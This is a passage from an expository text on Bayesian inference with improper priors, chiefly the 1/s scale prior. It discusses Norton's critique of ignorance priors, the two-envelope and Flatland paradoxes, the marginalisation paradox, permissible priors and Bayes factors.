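Under the last interpretation, the prior need not describe anything. Jeffreys moved towards this view over time. In 1931, he held that a proposition has exactly one probability given the data, and that anyone who assigned a different one was wrong. Kass and Wasserman document that the passage stating this is missing from the 1957 edition of *Scientific Inference*. By then he was comparing priors to units of measurement. He still believed in an initial state of no opinion, but he no longer required a unique way to express it.

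A convention has to be useful rather than true, and the exact coverage of the 1/s prior is a good reason to adopt it for measurement errors. But the comparison with units goes too far, because switching from 1/s to the flat prior changes the conclusion, as the medians of 1.20 and 2.10 mg show, while switching from milligrams to ounces only changes how the conclusion is expressed. Kass and Wasserman themselves think it dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. And if 1/s is only a convention, the 84% probability it gives that s is below 5 mg describes a person's belief only if they are willing to adopt it as their own.

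### Almost certain that the error is astronomical

Taken literally, 1/s seems to commit the technicians to an absurd belief. If we cut the prior off at 10^(−1000) and 10^1000 mg, it covers 2,000 decades. The balance's range takes up seven of them, so the probability that s falls within that range is 0.35%, and wider limits make it smaller still. Someone who held this belief would be almost certain that the typical error is either unimaginably large or small, and would be astonished, as no technician would be, when the first reading missed by 1 mg.

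Anyone who regards 1/s as an idealisation can answer that the technicians never held such a belief. Their real prior runs only from 0.1 mg to 1 kg, and the absurdity comes from applying the formula outside the range it was meant for. This is a good answer, but it concedes that the log-uniform distribution on that range describes their belief, and 1/s does not.

A follower of Rényi can answer that the question has no meaning, since "given all positive values" is not a permitted condition. However, the theory does allow conditioning on s lying between 10^(−1000) and 10^1000 mg. If the technicians were told that s lies in this range, then under the theory they would have to be 99.65% sure that s lies outside the range of the balance. They already knew that s was between those limits, so being told so should not change what they believe. The objection therefore still applies in a conditional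 form, unless Rényi's theory is combined with limits on which conditions one takes seriously.

The objection does not apply to the convention, because a convention expresses no expectations, but the convention also does not describe what the technicians believe. The 1/s prior can arguably describe part of a belief, namely the relative weights someone gives to the scales they consider possible.

### Norton's argument

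Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that no probability distribution, proper or improper, can describe complete ignorance. He starts from a principle he considers almost a platitude, that if two descriptions of the same possibilities are perfectly symmetric, differing only in their labels, someone ignorant must have the same beliefs under both. The symmetry is perfect only if the formula that converts the first description into the second also converts the second back into the first. Swapping wine and water meets this condition, because it turns a ratio w into 1/w and 1/w back into w.

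Jaynes's change of units does not make the two situations exactly alike, because the technician and the colleague know that one of their numbers is 1,000 times the other. Norton thinks that Jaynes needed plausibility to dismiss this slight difference. The gap is fairly small, because a rescaling can be split into two steps that are each their own inverse, much as Norton himself splits a shift along a line into two mirror reflections. Replacing s by t = 1/s and then t by a/t turns s into a × s. But the reciprocal of a typical error is not a typical error, so this repair works only for someone who doesn't know what kind of quantity s is.

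The main argument is that ignorance brings too many symmetries. Suppose all we know about x is that it lies between 0 and 1. Two other descriptions are

x′ = 1 − x and x″ = 1 − √(2x − x²).

x′ and x″ also run from 0 to 1, and both formulas are their own inverses, so x, x′ and x″ should all have the same prior. x is below 0.2 exactly when x′ is above 0.8, and exactly when x″ is above 0.4. The range from 0.8 to 1 must therefore have the same probability as the range from 0.4 to 1, so the values between 0.4 and 0.8 have probability 0. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 shows that every other part of the range also has probability 0, so the total is 0 instead of 1.

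The proof subtracts one probability from another, so it doesn't apply directly to priors with infinite mass at the ends. But improper priors have the same problem. If we know only that a number s is positive, we can describe it equally well by the positive number s′ for which e^(−s) + e^(−s′) = 1, and this relation is also symmetric. The range of s from 1 to 2 corresponds to the range of s′ from about 0.145 to 0.459. Under the 1/s prior, the first range has a mass of 0.69 and the second 1.15, although the two should be equal. Only the 1/s prior gives a range the same mass whatever unit s is measured in, and it fails this second test, so no prior passes both.

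Norton concludes that we should keep the principle and give up probability. He represents complete ignorance by a single degree of belief, I, that applies to every statement that could be either true or false. In his argument, someone expects a coded message and has no idea whether its content is true, then learns that in the code book actually in use each number stands for the opposite statement. If this doesn't change their degrees of belief, a statement and its negation must have the same degree. If A implies B, then B must have at least the degree of A, and "not A" at least the degree of "not B". Since negation doesn't change the degree, A must also have at least the degree of B, so the two are equal. The technicians would have the same degree of belief that s is between 1 and 10 mg, that it is between 1 and 100 mg, and that it is not between 1 and 10 mg.

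That recognisably describes having no idea, but it is useless as a starting point for learning by Bayes' theorem. Norton shows that if we kept the usual rule for conditional probabilities, someone completely ignorant about 1,000 rival possibilities would become certain of the first on learning that one of the first 999 was true. He therefore gives up that rule as well as addition. The technicians could hold Norton's state of ignorance before their first reading, but they would need another rule to get from it to the 84%.

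### Ignorant of what?

Jaynes's answer follows from his demand for a list of the transformations that leave our knowledge unchanged. Different lists define different states of ignorance. The technicians know that s is a typical error and that it stretches the distribution of the readings. Jaynes points out that someone who knows the form of that distribution can hardly be ignorant of this. Given that knowledge, a change of unit is still a symmetry, but the relation e^(−s) + e^(−s′) = 1 is not, because s′ does not stretch anything.

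Norton calls this circular. He quotes Jaynes's 1973 admission that the wine and water puzzle may leave so much unspecified that no prior can satisfy all the resulting symmetries. Jaynes dropped the admission from the final version of this work, published in 2003, and described such cases as too vague to have a solution. Norton objects that they are too vague only for a method that requires a probability distribution.

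The charge is fair for the puzzle, where our only reason for leaving out particular symmetries is that we want an answer. It is much weaker for the balance, where the likelihood determines which symmetries to use, and Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood in any case. Norton's and Jaynes's views are also closer than they look. Norton suggests calling the priors that Jaynes derives "partial ignorance" priors, and Jaynes himself treats 1/s as the prior of someone who knows that s is a scale parameter but not what its value is. Their real disagreement is over whether a theory of belief has to represent someone who does not even know that s is a scale parameter.

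### Sets of priors

A different response is to represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions. The statistician Peter Walley developed this approach in the most detail. Instead of one probability that s is below 5 mg, the technicians have a range, from the lowest probability that any prior in their set gives to the highest. Total ignorance is represented by the set of all proper priors, which gives a range of 0 to 1 for every statement that isn't settled in advance. Norton grants that this set treats possibilities alike, since for every prior that favours one possibility it contains a counterpart that favours another. But he objects that the set changes when statements are swapped with their negations. If three rival possibilities have probabilities of 1/3 each, the swap gives each of them 2/3, and these add up to 2 instead of 1.

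The greater problem is that someone with this set never learns about s. One prior in the set puts all its probability on s being 1 mg, and another puts it all on 10 mg. A reading that misses by 1 mg changes neither, so the probability that s is below 5 mg still ranges from 0 to 1, and a thousand more readings would not narrow that range. Excluding such priors doesn't help, because however strongly the data favour small values of s, the set still contains a prior that gives some probability to every range of values but favours large ones strongly enough to outweigh the data.

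Learning from data is possible with a smaller set of priors. In the example with only fine and coarse balances, an error of more than 2 mg favours the coarse type by about 17 to 1. If the prior probability of a coarse balance ranges from 10% to 90%, the posterior probability after such an error ranges from 65% to over 99%. But somebody has to choose the 10% and 90% limits, which is the kind of choice that a prior for ignorance was meant to avoid.

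One set that fits the technicians' situation well contains all the log-uniform priors whose lower limit is at most 0.1 mg and whose upper limit is at least a kilogram. Before any reading, the probability that s is below 5 mg can be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the limits, so the set expresses ignorance on that point. After one reading that misses by 1 mg, every prior in the set puts that probability at 84%, to within one in a million, the same as 1/s does. The set still assumes that the range from 1 to 10 mg has a prior probability of at most 1/7, and that all decades within the limits are equally probable. But it shows how 1/s can give the right posterior for people who don't know the limits, even though it doesn't describe what any of them believes.

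A set of priors like this also shows when the data are insufficient for a firm conclusion. If a counter with click rate λ records no clicks for a time T, the probability that λT exceeds 0.1 can be between 0 and 29% under log-uniform priors whose lower limits on λT are 10⁻³ or less.

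## Does reasoning from improper priors lead to contradictions?

When a counter records no clicks, an observer using the 1/λ prior cannot assign a probability to any range of λ. Critics also object, more seriously, that reasoning from improper priors can give two incompatible answers to the same question. The most familiar example is a game with two envelopes.

### Two envelopes

One envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You pick one at random, open it and find *a* dollars. Would you do better to switch?

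The answer depends on the prior density g for the smaller of the two sums. Chalmers (1994), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, worked out the odds. If the smaller sum is a, the other envelope holds 2a. If the smaller sum is a/2, the other envelope holds a/2. A small range of width w around a corresponds to a range of width w for the smaller sum in the first case, but only w/2 in the second. The odds of double against half are therefore

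2g(a) : g(a/2).

With the prior 1/x for the smaller sum x, both sides equal 2/a, so double and half are equally likely whatever amount a you find. The other envelope then holds (2a + a/2)/2 = 1.25a on average, and switching seems to gain 25%. Since this is true for every a, you could switch without looking. But the same reasoning applies to the envelope you switch to, so you should then switch back.

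Under a proper prior, the other envelope can't be equally likely to hold double or half for every amount you might find in yours. Gill (2021) gives a short proof in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*. If the mean is finite, your envelope holds more on average when it is the larger one, so the probability that you have the larger one must depend on the amount you find. If the mean is infinite, the same argument works for the arctangent of the amounts, which is bounded and preserves their order.

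Cutting the 1/x prior off shows where the 25% comes from. Suppose the smaller sum is log-uniform between $1 and $1,024, a range of ten doublings:

| You find | Probability | The other envelope holds | Contribution to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 to $2 | 5% | double | +$0.07 |
| $2 to $1,024 | 90% | double or half, equally likely | +$36.86 |
| $1,024 to $2,048 | 5% | half | −$36.93 |

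The average gain from switching is exactly zero, because rare large losses cancel the gains from all other cases. Widening the range makes these losses rarer but larger. With a thousand doublings, you find an amount above the upper limit for the smaller sum (the bottom row) only 0.05% of the time, but the losses in those cases still cancel the gains from the rest. The improper prior has no upper limit, so the calculation leaves these losses out.

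Gill adds that the expected value is a poor guide even with proper priors that approximate the improper one. As a proper prior gets closer to making double and half equally likely for every amount, the smaller sum becomes almost certain to fall below any given fraction of its mean. Over any realistic number of games, a player's average winnings would probably stay far below that mean.

Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, found proper priors that also produce the puzzle, so it does not depend on impropriety. In one of them, the smaller sum is 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If you find $1, the other envelope must hold $2. If you find any larger amount a, the other holds double with probability 2/5 and half with probability 3/5, so it holds 1.1a on average. Switching therefore seems to gain at least 10% on average, whatever you find. *The Two-envelope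 Problem* (2015) also works through Broome's continuous example, a density of 1/(x + 1)², where the expected gain is always positive but less than 67 cents.

These priors must have infinite means. If the means were finite and switching had a positive expected gain for every amount, the other envelope would hold more than yours on average, which is impossible because you picked at random.

When the mean is infinite, "better for every amount" does not imply "better overall". In Broome's first example, the envelopes holding $1 and $2 contribute a gain of 1/6 of a dollar and an equal loss. The next pair contributes a gain and a loss of 2/9, the next 8/27, and so on, each a third larger than the last. If we group these terms by pair, each gain cancels an equal loss and the total is zero. If we group them by the amount in your envelope, each gain is set against the smaller loss from the pair below,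 so every group is positive. If we group them by the amount in the other envelope, every group is negative. The sum therefore depends on how the terms are grouped.

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, isolates this error with a game in which the two envelopes are filled independently. For each envelope, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and puts in 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each envelope has an infinite expected value, so whatever amount you find in one, you would rather have the other. Yet before you open one, you have no reason to prefer either. The paradox is therefore a reason to be careful with infinite means, which many proper distributions also have.

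### A bet on two unknown numbers

Another argument is meant to show that improper priors can lead to a certain loss of money. Suppose someone has a flat prior on each of two unknown positive numbers, x and y. By symmetry, they should think either number equally likely to be the larger, and should accept a bet that wins $4 if x is larger and loses $2 if y is. A bookmaker then reveals x. The prior on y puts finite mass below x and infinite mass above it, so y seems almost certain to be larger. The person should now accept a bet that wins $1 if y is larger and loses $100 if x is. Together, the two bets lose $1 if y is larger and $96 if x is.

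This version of the argument fails for the 1/s prior, which puts infinite mass on both sides of any value and so implies nothing about which number is larger. But the bookmaker can instead ask which number differs from 1 by the larger factor. The absolute value of ln s has a flat prior from 0 to ∞, so the same argument applies.

The argument depends on using infinite masses as probabilities. If we cut the flat priors off at some large N, the probability that y is larger than a known x is 1 − x/N. This is close to 1 only if x is small compared with N, and x is as uncertain as y. The $100 bet is attractive only if x is below N/101, which happens about 1% of the time, so there is no certain loss. The argument applies to someone who adopts the improper prior as betting odds before seeing any data, or who holds the corresponding finitely additive belief. So far, it does not apply to someone who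 uses the prior only to calculate a proper posterior.

### Flatland

In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone found a conflict that does affect proper posteriors, known as the Flatland paradox. Someone tosses a four-sided die many times and writes down the results. The faces are marked with two pairs of opposites, N and S, and E and W. Whenever two opposites stand next to each other, they cancel. The tosses N, E, W, N therefore leave the path N N.

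The person then tosses the die once more, applies the cancelling rule and shows us the result. We have to infer the path before the last toss.

1. Suppose we see N N. The earlier path could have been N, if the last toss was N. It could also have been N N N, N N E or N N W, if the last toss was S, W or E and cancelled the final symbol.
2. Each of these four paths had a probability of 1/4 of producing what we see.
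3. With a flat prior over paths, each therefore has a posterior probability of 1/4.
4. In three of the four cases the last toss cancelled a symbol, so the posterior probability of a cancellation is 3/4. The same is true for any other result, except that an empty path makes a cancellation certain.
5. But whatever the earlier path was, only one of the four faces could cancel its final symbol. The probability of a cancellation was therefore 1/4, or 0 if the path was empty.

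The probability of a cancellation is thus at least 3/4 given any data and at most 1/4 given any path. Stone called this a strong inconsistency, meaning that an event's posterior probability given any data exceeds its probability given any parameter value by a fixed margin. This can't happen under a proper prior, because the event's overall probability is then both an average of its probabilities given each data set and an average of its probabilities given each path.

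Someone who trusted the flat prior would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the last toss cancelled. Whatever the true path, the ticket is worth at most 25 cents on average, so they would lose an average of at least 45 cents per round. Kass and Wasserman describe a definition of coherence by David Heath and William Sudderth that rules this out. An inference is coherent if nobody can combine a finite number of bets at its odds to guarantee an expected profit above some fixed positive amount, whatever the parameter is. This is essentially the same as having no strong inconsistency.

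The flat prior causes the trouble. There are 4 paths of length 1, 12 of length 2, 36 of length 3 and, in general, 4 × 3^(l−1) of length l. A prior that is flat over paths therefore gives each length three times the weight of the one before. This is why, after we see N N, the three longer paths together have more weight than the single shorter one. With a prior that is flat in length instead, each longer path in the example has 1/9 of the weight of the shorter one. The posterior probability of a cancellation is then (3/9)/(1 + 3/9) = 1/4, which agrees with the die.

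Fraser, Monette and Ng published a similar example with whole numbers in 1985. The unknown θ is a positive whole number, and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1 or θ/2 rounded down. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is 2x or 2x + 1 is 2/3, but for any θ this is true only 1/3 of the time. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié point out that the example has the same structure as Flatland when the numbers are written in binary, because the observation either adds a digit to θ or removes one. A flat prior doubles the total weight with each extra binary digit. The prior 1/θ gives numbers of each length about the same total weight, which lowers the posterior probability to about 1/3. Berger and colleagues recommend this prior for the problem.

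### The marginalisation paradox

Philip Dawid, Stone and James Zidek described a different conflict in 1973, which arises when there are two ways to calculate the same posterior. In their change-point example, as Kass and Wasserman present it, exponential waiting times change rate at an unknown point in the series.

Suppose an observer records the waits between clicks of a radiation counter. The clicks arrive at an unknown rate η until someone moves the source closer, which multiplies the rate by 10. The observer records waits of 10, 3 and 1 minutes, knows that the move came after either the first wait or the second, and assigns the two possibilities equal prior probability.

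Let S be the total of the waits before the move plus ten times the total after it, with the first wait as the unit of time. S is 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5 if the move came after the first wait, and 1.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.3 if it came after the second. With three waits and a flat prior for η, integrating over η gives each possibility a weight of

10^(number of waits after the move) / S⁴.

The weights are 100/625 and 10/28.0, so the observer assigns a probability of 69% to the move having come after the second wait. The result depends only on the ratios of the waits, so it would be the same if they had all been ten times as long.

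The observer tells an assistant the ratios but not the times. The distribution of the ratios does not depend on η, so the assistant needs no prior for it. The likelihood of the ratios is the same expression with S³ in place of S⁴, which gives weights of 100/125 and 10/12.2 and a probability of 51%. The observer also used only the ratios, yet reached a different answer. Changing the prior for when the move happened wouldn't reconcile the two answers for all data, because their weights differ by a factor of S, which depends on the waits.

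With a proper prior for η, the assistant and the observer would have to agree. The assistant's probability would be an average of the observer's probabilities over all possible lengths of the first wait. If the observer's probability is the same for every length, the average must equal it. But the flat prior gives the possible lengths an infinite total weight, so the average is undefined.

The prior 1/η removes the conflict in this example because it lowers the power of S in the observer's formula from four to three, so both arrive at 51%. The disagreement again comes from the flat prior for a rate, not from impropriety itself, since 1/η is just as improper.

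Jaynes argued against this paradox for years and thought it had done "far more damage to the cause of scientific inference than any other". In a draft chapter of his book, *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), he blamed such problems on the careless use of infinite sets. He thought Dawid and colleagues had reasoned intuitively about improper quantities when they should have taken limits of proper ones. He argued that a careful analysis would show that the observer and the assistant had different prior information, so their answers ought to differ. Others, including the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, were also sceptical. *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* responds to a later claim that a rigorous theory of conditioning had exposed a flaw in the paradox.

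Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes’ Law*, observes that both sides accepted that an improper prior has meaning only as a limit of proper ones, but they took the limit differently. Jaynes kept the data fixed and let the proper priors widen, which leads to the usual posterior. Stone required the posteriors from the proper priors to be close to the limiting posterior on average over the data those priors predict. Wallstrom reports that posteriors obtained by Stone's kind of limit do not produce the marginalisation paradox. The observer's result from the full data and the assistant's result from the ratios are then limits of the same proper posteriors.

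So Jaynes was right that limits of proper priors resolve the problem, but the limits he used do not.

### Close for every data set, wrong for most

A simple example shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose the technicians weigh a stone on a balance whose errors have a known standard deviation of 1 mg. They use the improper prior e^(2μ) for its weight μ, which strongly favours heavy stones. The posterior after a reading x is a normal distribution centred on x + 2 mg. It gives an 84% probability that the stone weighs at least 1 mg more than the reading, but for any true weight, only 16% of readings are that far below it.

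Wallstrom discusses this example, which is also Stone's, using normal priors that approximate the improper one. With a prior mean of 200 mg and a standard deviation of 10 mg, a reading of 0 mg gives a posterior centred on 1.98 mg, close to the 2 mg that the improper prior gives. But someone with this normal prior expects a reading of about 200 mg, which would give a posterior centred on 200 mg, whereas the improper prior would give 202 mg. As the normal priors get wider, their posteriors at any fixed reading approach the improper prior's posterior. However, the centres of these priors move upwards faster than their widths grow, so the readings they predict end up far above that fixed reading.

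Flatland works the same way. Suppose we allow only paths up to some large length p and make them all equally likely. Two thirds of them have length p. The observed path then has length p or p + 1 two thirds of the time. When it does, the last toss cannot have been a cancellation, because the earlier path would have been longer than p. In the remaining third, the probability of a cancellation is 3/4. The overall probability of a cancellation is therefore 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, as it should be. For any particular observed path, the improper prior gives the right answer once p is large enough, but whatever p we choose, it is badly wrong two thirds of the time.

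This is why Berger and colleagues average the distance between the cut-off and full posteriors over the data. They call a prior permissible if it gives a proper posterior for all possible data and this average shrinks to zero for at least one sequence of widening limits. They measure the distance by an average log ratio of the two densities, but the largest difference between the two posteriors' probabilities for the same event is easier to interpret.

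The traveller who sees two trams provides a worked example if we treat the number of trams, N, as continuous. Let m be the highest tram number the traveller sees.

- With a flat prior, the full posterior gives a probability of m/b to values of N above a limit b. For any fixed m, this goes to zero as b grows. But if N is spread evenly between 0 and b, it averages b/2, and m averages two thirds of N. The average discrepancy is therefore 1/3, however large b is.
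- With the 1/N prior cut off at a and b, the average discrepancy is about 1/(2 ln(b/a)). That is 3.6% for a range of six decades and 0.36% for sixty.

The 1/N prior, unlike the flat prior, therefore approximates what a traveller with very wide limits would conclude. The discrepancy shrinks slowly because it comes from data near the two limits, and their share of the range is inversely proportional to the number of decades.

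### What a strong inconsistency rules out

Berger and colleagues suspected from examples that permissible priors could not be strongly inconsistent. In October 2026, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved this and the stronger result that if an improper prior leads to a strong inconsistency, no sequence of proper priors approximates it in the averaged sense, whether or not those priors are truncations of it.

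To prove this, suppose the improper prior gives an event a posterior probability of at least β for all data, while the event's probability is at most α for every parameter value, with α < β. Because any proper prior can be normalised, its posterior probabilities for the event, averaged over the data it predicts, equal the event's overall probability, which is at most α. The improper prior's posterior probabilities average at least β over the same data, so the two posterior probabilities differ by at least β − α on average.

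In Flatland the margin is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. When the paths are cut off at length p, the posteriors differ by 3/4 in two thirds of cases, which averages exactly 1/2, so no proper prior can give a smaller average discrepancy than this cut-off. For the two trams, the flat prior gives a posterior probability of 1/2 that N is more than twice the highest number seen, but for any N this is true only 1/4 of the time. The average discrepancy must therefore be at least 1/4 by the theorem, and the calculation gave 1/3.

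The converse of the theorem is false. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct a prior that leads to no inconsistency but cannot be approximated in their averaged sense. Berger and colleagues give a similar example, in which the observation exceeds the unknown location by an amount with an extremely heavy-tailed distribution. A flat prior for the location gives intervals with exact coverage, but the prior is not permissible with one observation.

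Permissible priors can also have a milder fault, which Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call weak inconsistency. The posterior probability of some event exceeds its probability given any parameter value, as before, but the gap can shrink towards zero. Their example is the prior 1 + e^θ for the location θ of a normal observation x with standard deviation 1. Given any θ, the probability that θ is above x is 1/2. The posterior probability is always higher. It is 71% for x = 0 and 84% for large positive x, but approaches 1/2 for large negative x.

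Cut-off versions of this prior approximate it only for some choices of limits. With limits of −n and n, the posteriors differ by 52% on average for large n. If the lower limit moves outwards much faster, to −e^(2n), the difference goes to zero, because nearly all the data then fall where the prior is almost flat. One successful sequence of limits is enough for the prior to be permissible. This example contradicts Berger and colleagues' suspicion that if one sequence worked, all of them would.

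### Where this leaves 1/s

For most pure scales, a single observation is enough to make the 1/s prior permissible. This holds whenever the logarithm of the observation's size does not have extremely heavy tails, as with normal errors and numbers drawn evenly from a range. Berger and colleagues also prove that further observations never increase the average discrepancy. The 2026 theorem therefore implies that 1/s is free of strong inconsistency in these problems.

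No other power of s has this advantage. After n test readings with normal errors, the prior s^(−a) gives SS/s² a chi-squared posterior distribution with n + a − 1 degrees of freedom, whereas its distribution over repeated tests has n. Unless a is 1, the two distributions differ in the same way for all data and every s. For example, after two readings a flat prior on s gives a 68% probability that s exceeds √SS, but for any s this happens in only 39% of repeated tests. The coverage failures of the other priors are therefore strong inconsistencies. This is a better argument against them than Jeffreys's comparison of the masses at the two ends, because it uses only proper posteriors.

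However, the 1/s prior is weakly inconsistent. After one test reading, the posterior median M is 1.48 times the size of the miss, and M is above s in half of repeated tests. The inconsistency concerns the event that s differs from 1 mg by a larger factor than M does. If M is above 1 mg, the event occurs when s is above M, which has posterior probability 1/2, or when s is below 1/M. Its posterior probability is therefore more than 1/2, and the same holds if M is below 1 mg. But for a given s above 1 mg, the event requires M to lie between 1/s and s, which is less likely than M being below s. Its probability over repeated tests is therefore less than 1/2, and the same holds for any other s.

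A bookmaker could exploit this by offering the technicians even-money bets on the event, which they would accept and, on average, lose. But the bookmaker can't guarantee any fixed average profit. The posterior probability is 64% after a miss of 1 mg, but indistinguishable from 50% after a miss of a gram. The bets are clearly unfair only if s is near the value the bookmaker has chosen, and technicians who had reason to expect such a value would not use 1/s. This seems a minor problem compared with the fixed losses in Flatland.

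### Richer models

These safeguards weaken as models get more complicated. If the stone's weight μ is also unknown, the prior that is flat in μ and proportional to 1/s remains free of strong inconsistency, but the prior 1/s² from Jeffreys's general rule does not. With two readings, its 95% upper bound for s holds only 75% of the time whatever μ and s are, which is 20 percentage points too low.

According to Wallstrom's summary, Stone proved that, for models with a group of transformations, the usual posterior is a limit in the averaged sense only if the prior is the right Haar prior and the group is amenable. Roughly, a group is amenable if we can choose wide limits so that the region near the edge is a negligible share of the whole. Shifts and rescalings have this property, because on a logarithmic scale the edges of a long range take up little of it. The paths in Flatland do not, because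 whatever maximum length we set, most paths have that length. The transformations that mix several measured variables, which are the natural ones for estimating a table of variances and correlations, also lack this property. Kass and Wasserman report a proof by Morris Eaton and Sudderth that even the right Haar prior is incoherent in a standard analysis of this kind, which compares several groups on several measurements at once.

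In models that contain a scale, the posterior can also be improper for some or all data. The prior 1/λ for the click rate λ is permissible if the observer records a waiting time, but not if the observer counts clicks in a fixed time, because a count of zero gives an improper posterior. The prior 1/τ for the spread τ between groups measured with error never gives a proper posterior.

Coherence prevents conflicts between probabilities given the data and probabilities given the parameters, but other ways of dividing up the possibilities can still produce conflicts. Kass and Wasserman note that coherence can be lost when someone conditions on further information or combines two coherent inferences. A coherent posterior can still give poor estimates. The flat prior on the offsets of 100 balances is coherent, yet it led to a large overestimate of the sum of their squares. Charles Stein proved that,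 for three or more such offsets, another set of estimates has a smaller average squared error than the posterior means from the flat prior, whatever the true offsets are.

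## Can the 1/s prior be used to compare hypotheses?

Suppose the seller of the balance claims that its typical error is exactly 1 mg. The technicians make five test readings, with errors of 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 mg, and want to know how strongly these errors count against the claim. They can get a proper posterior for s from the 1/s prior, but they can't answer this question with that prior alone.

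### A constant that does not cancel

Bayesians compare two hypotheses with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If the hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor equals their odds after the data. Here the seller's hypothesis fixes s at 1 mg. The rival hypothesis leaves s unknown and gives it the prior c/s, where c is some positive constant. The Bayes factor in favour of the rival is

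c ∫ likelihood(s) ds/s ÷ likelihood(1 mg).

The constant c cancels in estimation, but here it multiplies only the numerator of the Bayes factor, because the seller's hypothesis needs no prior for s. The squared misses add up to 20 mg², and the Bayes factor is 46.3c. Since any value of c gives the same improper prior, the Bayes factor could be any positive number.

To get a definite c, we have to cut the prior off. Between 10^(−N) and 10^N mg, the log-uniform distribution has c = 1/(2N ln 10). The table also shows a flat prior with the same limits:

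| Limits (mg) | c | Bayes factor, log-uniform prior | Bayes factor, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10³ | 0.072 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰ | 0.0072 | 0.34 | 10⁻²⁸ |

Under the log-uniform prior, the data count 3.4 to 1 against the seller with the narrower limits, but 3 to 1 in the seller's favour with the wider ones. The posterior for s hardly changes. In both cases its median is 2.1 mg and its 95% interval runs from 1.25 to 4.9 mg, which excludes the seller's figure.

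The Bayes factor falls because a wider prior puts more of its probability on values of s that fit the data badly. That penalty is fair if someone really thought those values possible, but not if they chose the limits for convenience. The log-uniform prior gives every decade equal probability, so ten times as many decades reduce the Bayes factor tenfold. The flat prior puts most of its probability in the top decade, so each decade added at the top reduces the Bayes factor by another factor of ten. The technicians know something about the limits. With the balance's own limits of 0.1 mg and one kilogram, the log-uniform prior gives a Bayes factor of 2.9.

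As the limits widen without end, the seller's claim becomes certain under both priors, whatever the readings are. This is Bartlett's paradox, named after Maurice Bartlett, who described it in 1957. Strachan and van Dijk (2014), in *Divergent Priors and Well Behaved Bayes Factors*, trace it to the ratio of the total masses of the two hypotheses' priors, which is a factor in every Bayes factor. If both hypotheses have flat priors over unlimited ranges, the one with fewer unknowns gets probability 1.

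### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A better-known puzzle, which Jeffreys raised in 1939 and Dennis Lindley in 1957, has the same source. Suppose the technicians take n readings of the empty balance to find out whether it has an offset μ, and that they know s to be 1 mg. They summarise the data by t, the average reading divided by its standard error of 1/√n mg. If t is 3, an ordinary significance test gives a p-value of 0.27%, whatever n is. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there is no offset.) The Bayes factor in favour of an offset does depend on n:

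| Readings | Average reading (mg) | Bayes factor, normal prior with standard deviation 1 mg | Bayes factor, log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 18 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.0095 | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| 100 million | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 10⁻¹² |

With 100,000 readings, the significance test rejects the hypothesis of no offset, while the Bayes factor computed with the normal prior favours that hypothesis by more than 3 to 1. With t fixed, the offsets that fit the data lie in a range whose width shrinks like 1/√n. The normal prior is almost flat near zero, so the prior probability of that range shrinks at the same rate. The Bayes factor falls here because the range narrows, whereas in the test of the seller's claim it fell because the prior widened.

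Fowlie looked for a prior that would make the Bayes factor independent of n, the number of readings. Raising n while t stays fixed only rescales the problem, so the prior is c/|μ|, which is the 1/s prior applied to the size of the offset μ. But c is still arbitrary, and the integral over μ is infinite because a tiny offset gives almost the same readings as no offset.

The last column of the table shows the effect of cutting this prior off. The Bayes factor barely changes until the average reading falls below the lower limit, then falls sharply. The cut-off therefore only delays the paradox, though Fowlie points out that the delay may be longer than any realistic experiment. Fowlie argues that the paradox is no longer troubling, because every proper prior favours offsets of some particular size. The test compares zero with offsets of that size, and zero fits better once there are enough readings.

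Widening the limits is less harmful here than in the test of the seller's claim. If both limits move outwards equally fast on a logarithmic scale, half of the prior probability ends up on offsets too small to detect. These fit the data as well as zero does, so the Bayes factor tends to 1/2 instead of 0. But it tends to 1/2 for every t, so a very wide prior still makes the test useless.

### An unknown scale in both hypotheses

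In practice the technicians would not know s when they test for an offset. If s has the prior c/s under both hypotheses, the constant c multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the Bayes factor and cancels. If the prior is instead log-uniform between two limits, the Bayes factor approaches a fixed value as the limits widen. Strachan and van Dijk describe this as a generally accepted exception to the rule against improper priors in model comparison. The exception requires a proper prior, given s, for every unknown that the hypotheses don't share.

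With the 1/s prior, the hypotheses can also define s slightly differently without affecting the Bayes factor. Suppose the technicians compare normal errors with some other distribution, and s is the standard deviation in one hypothesis and the average size of an error in the other. Within a given distribution, one of these is a fixed multiple of the other, and multiplying s by a constant leaves ds/s unchanged. With a flat prior, switching from one definition to the other would multiply or divide the Bayes factor by that constant.

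Jeffreys built his test of a normal mean on this exception. One hypothesis sets the offset μ to zero and the other leaves it unknown. Both give s the prior 1/s. The second hypothesis also needs a prior for μ, and Jeffreys gave the ratio δ = μ/s the Cauchy density

1/(π(1 + δ²)),

which puts a probability of 1/2 on offsets smaller than the typical error. If ten readings of the empty balance average three standard errors from zero, with the standard error now estimated from the readings, the Bayes factor is 4.4 in favour of an offset. The usual t test gives a p-value of 1.5% for the same data.

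The prior for δ has to be proper because the hypothesis of no offset contains no δ, so nothing would cancel the arbitrary constant in an improper prior. Its width matters for the same reason. A Cauchy prior 100 times as wide would change the result from 4.4 to 1 in favour of an offset to 12 to 1 against one.

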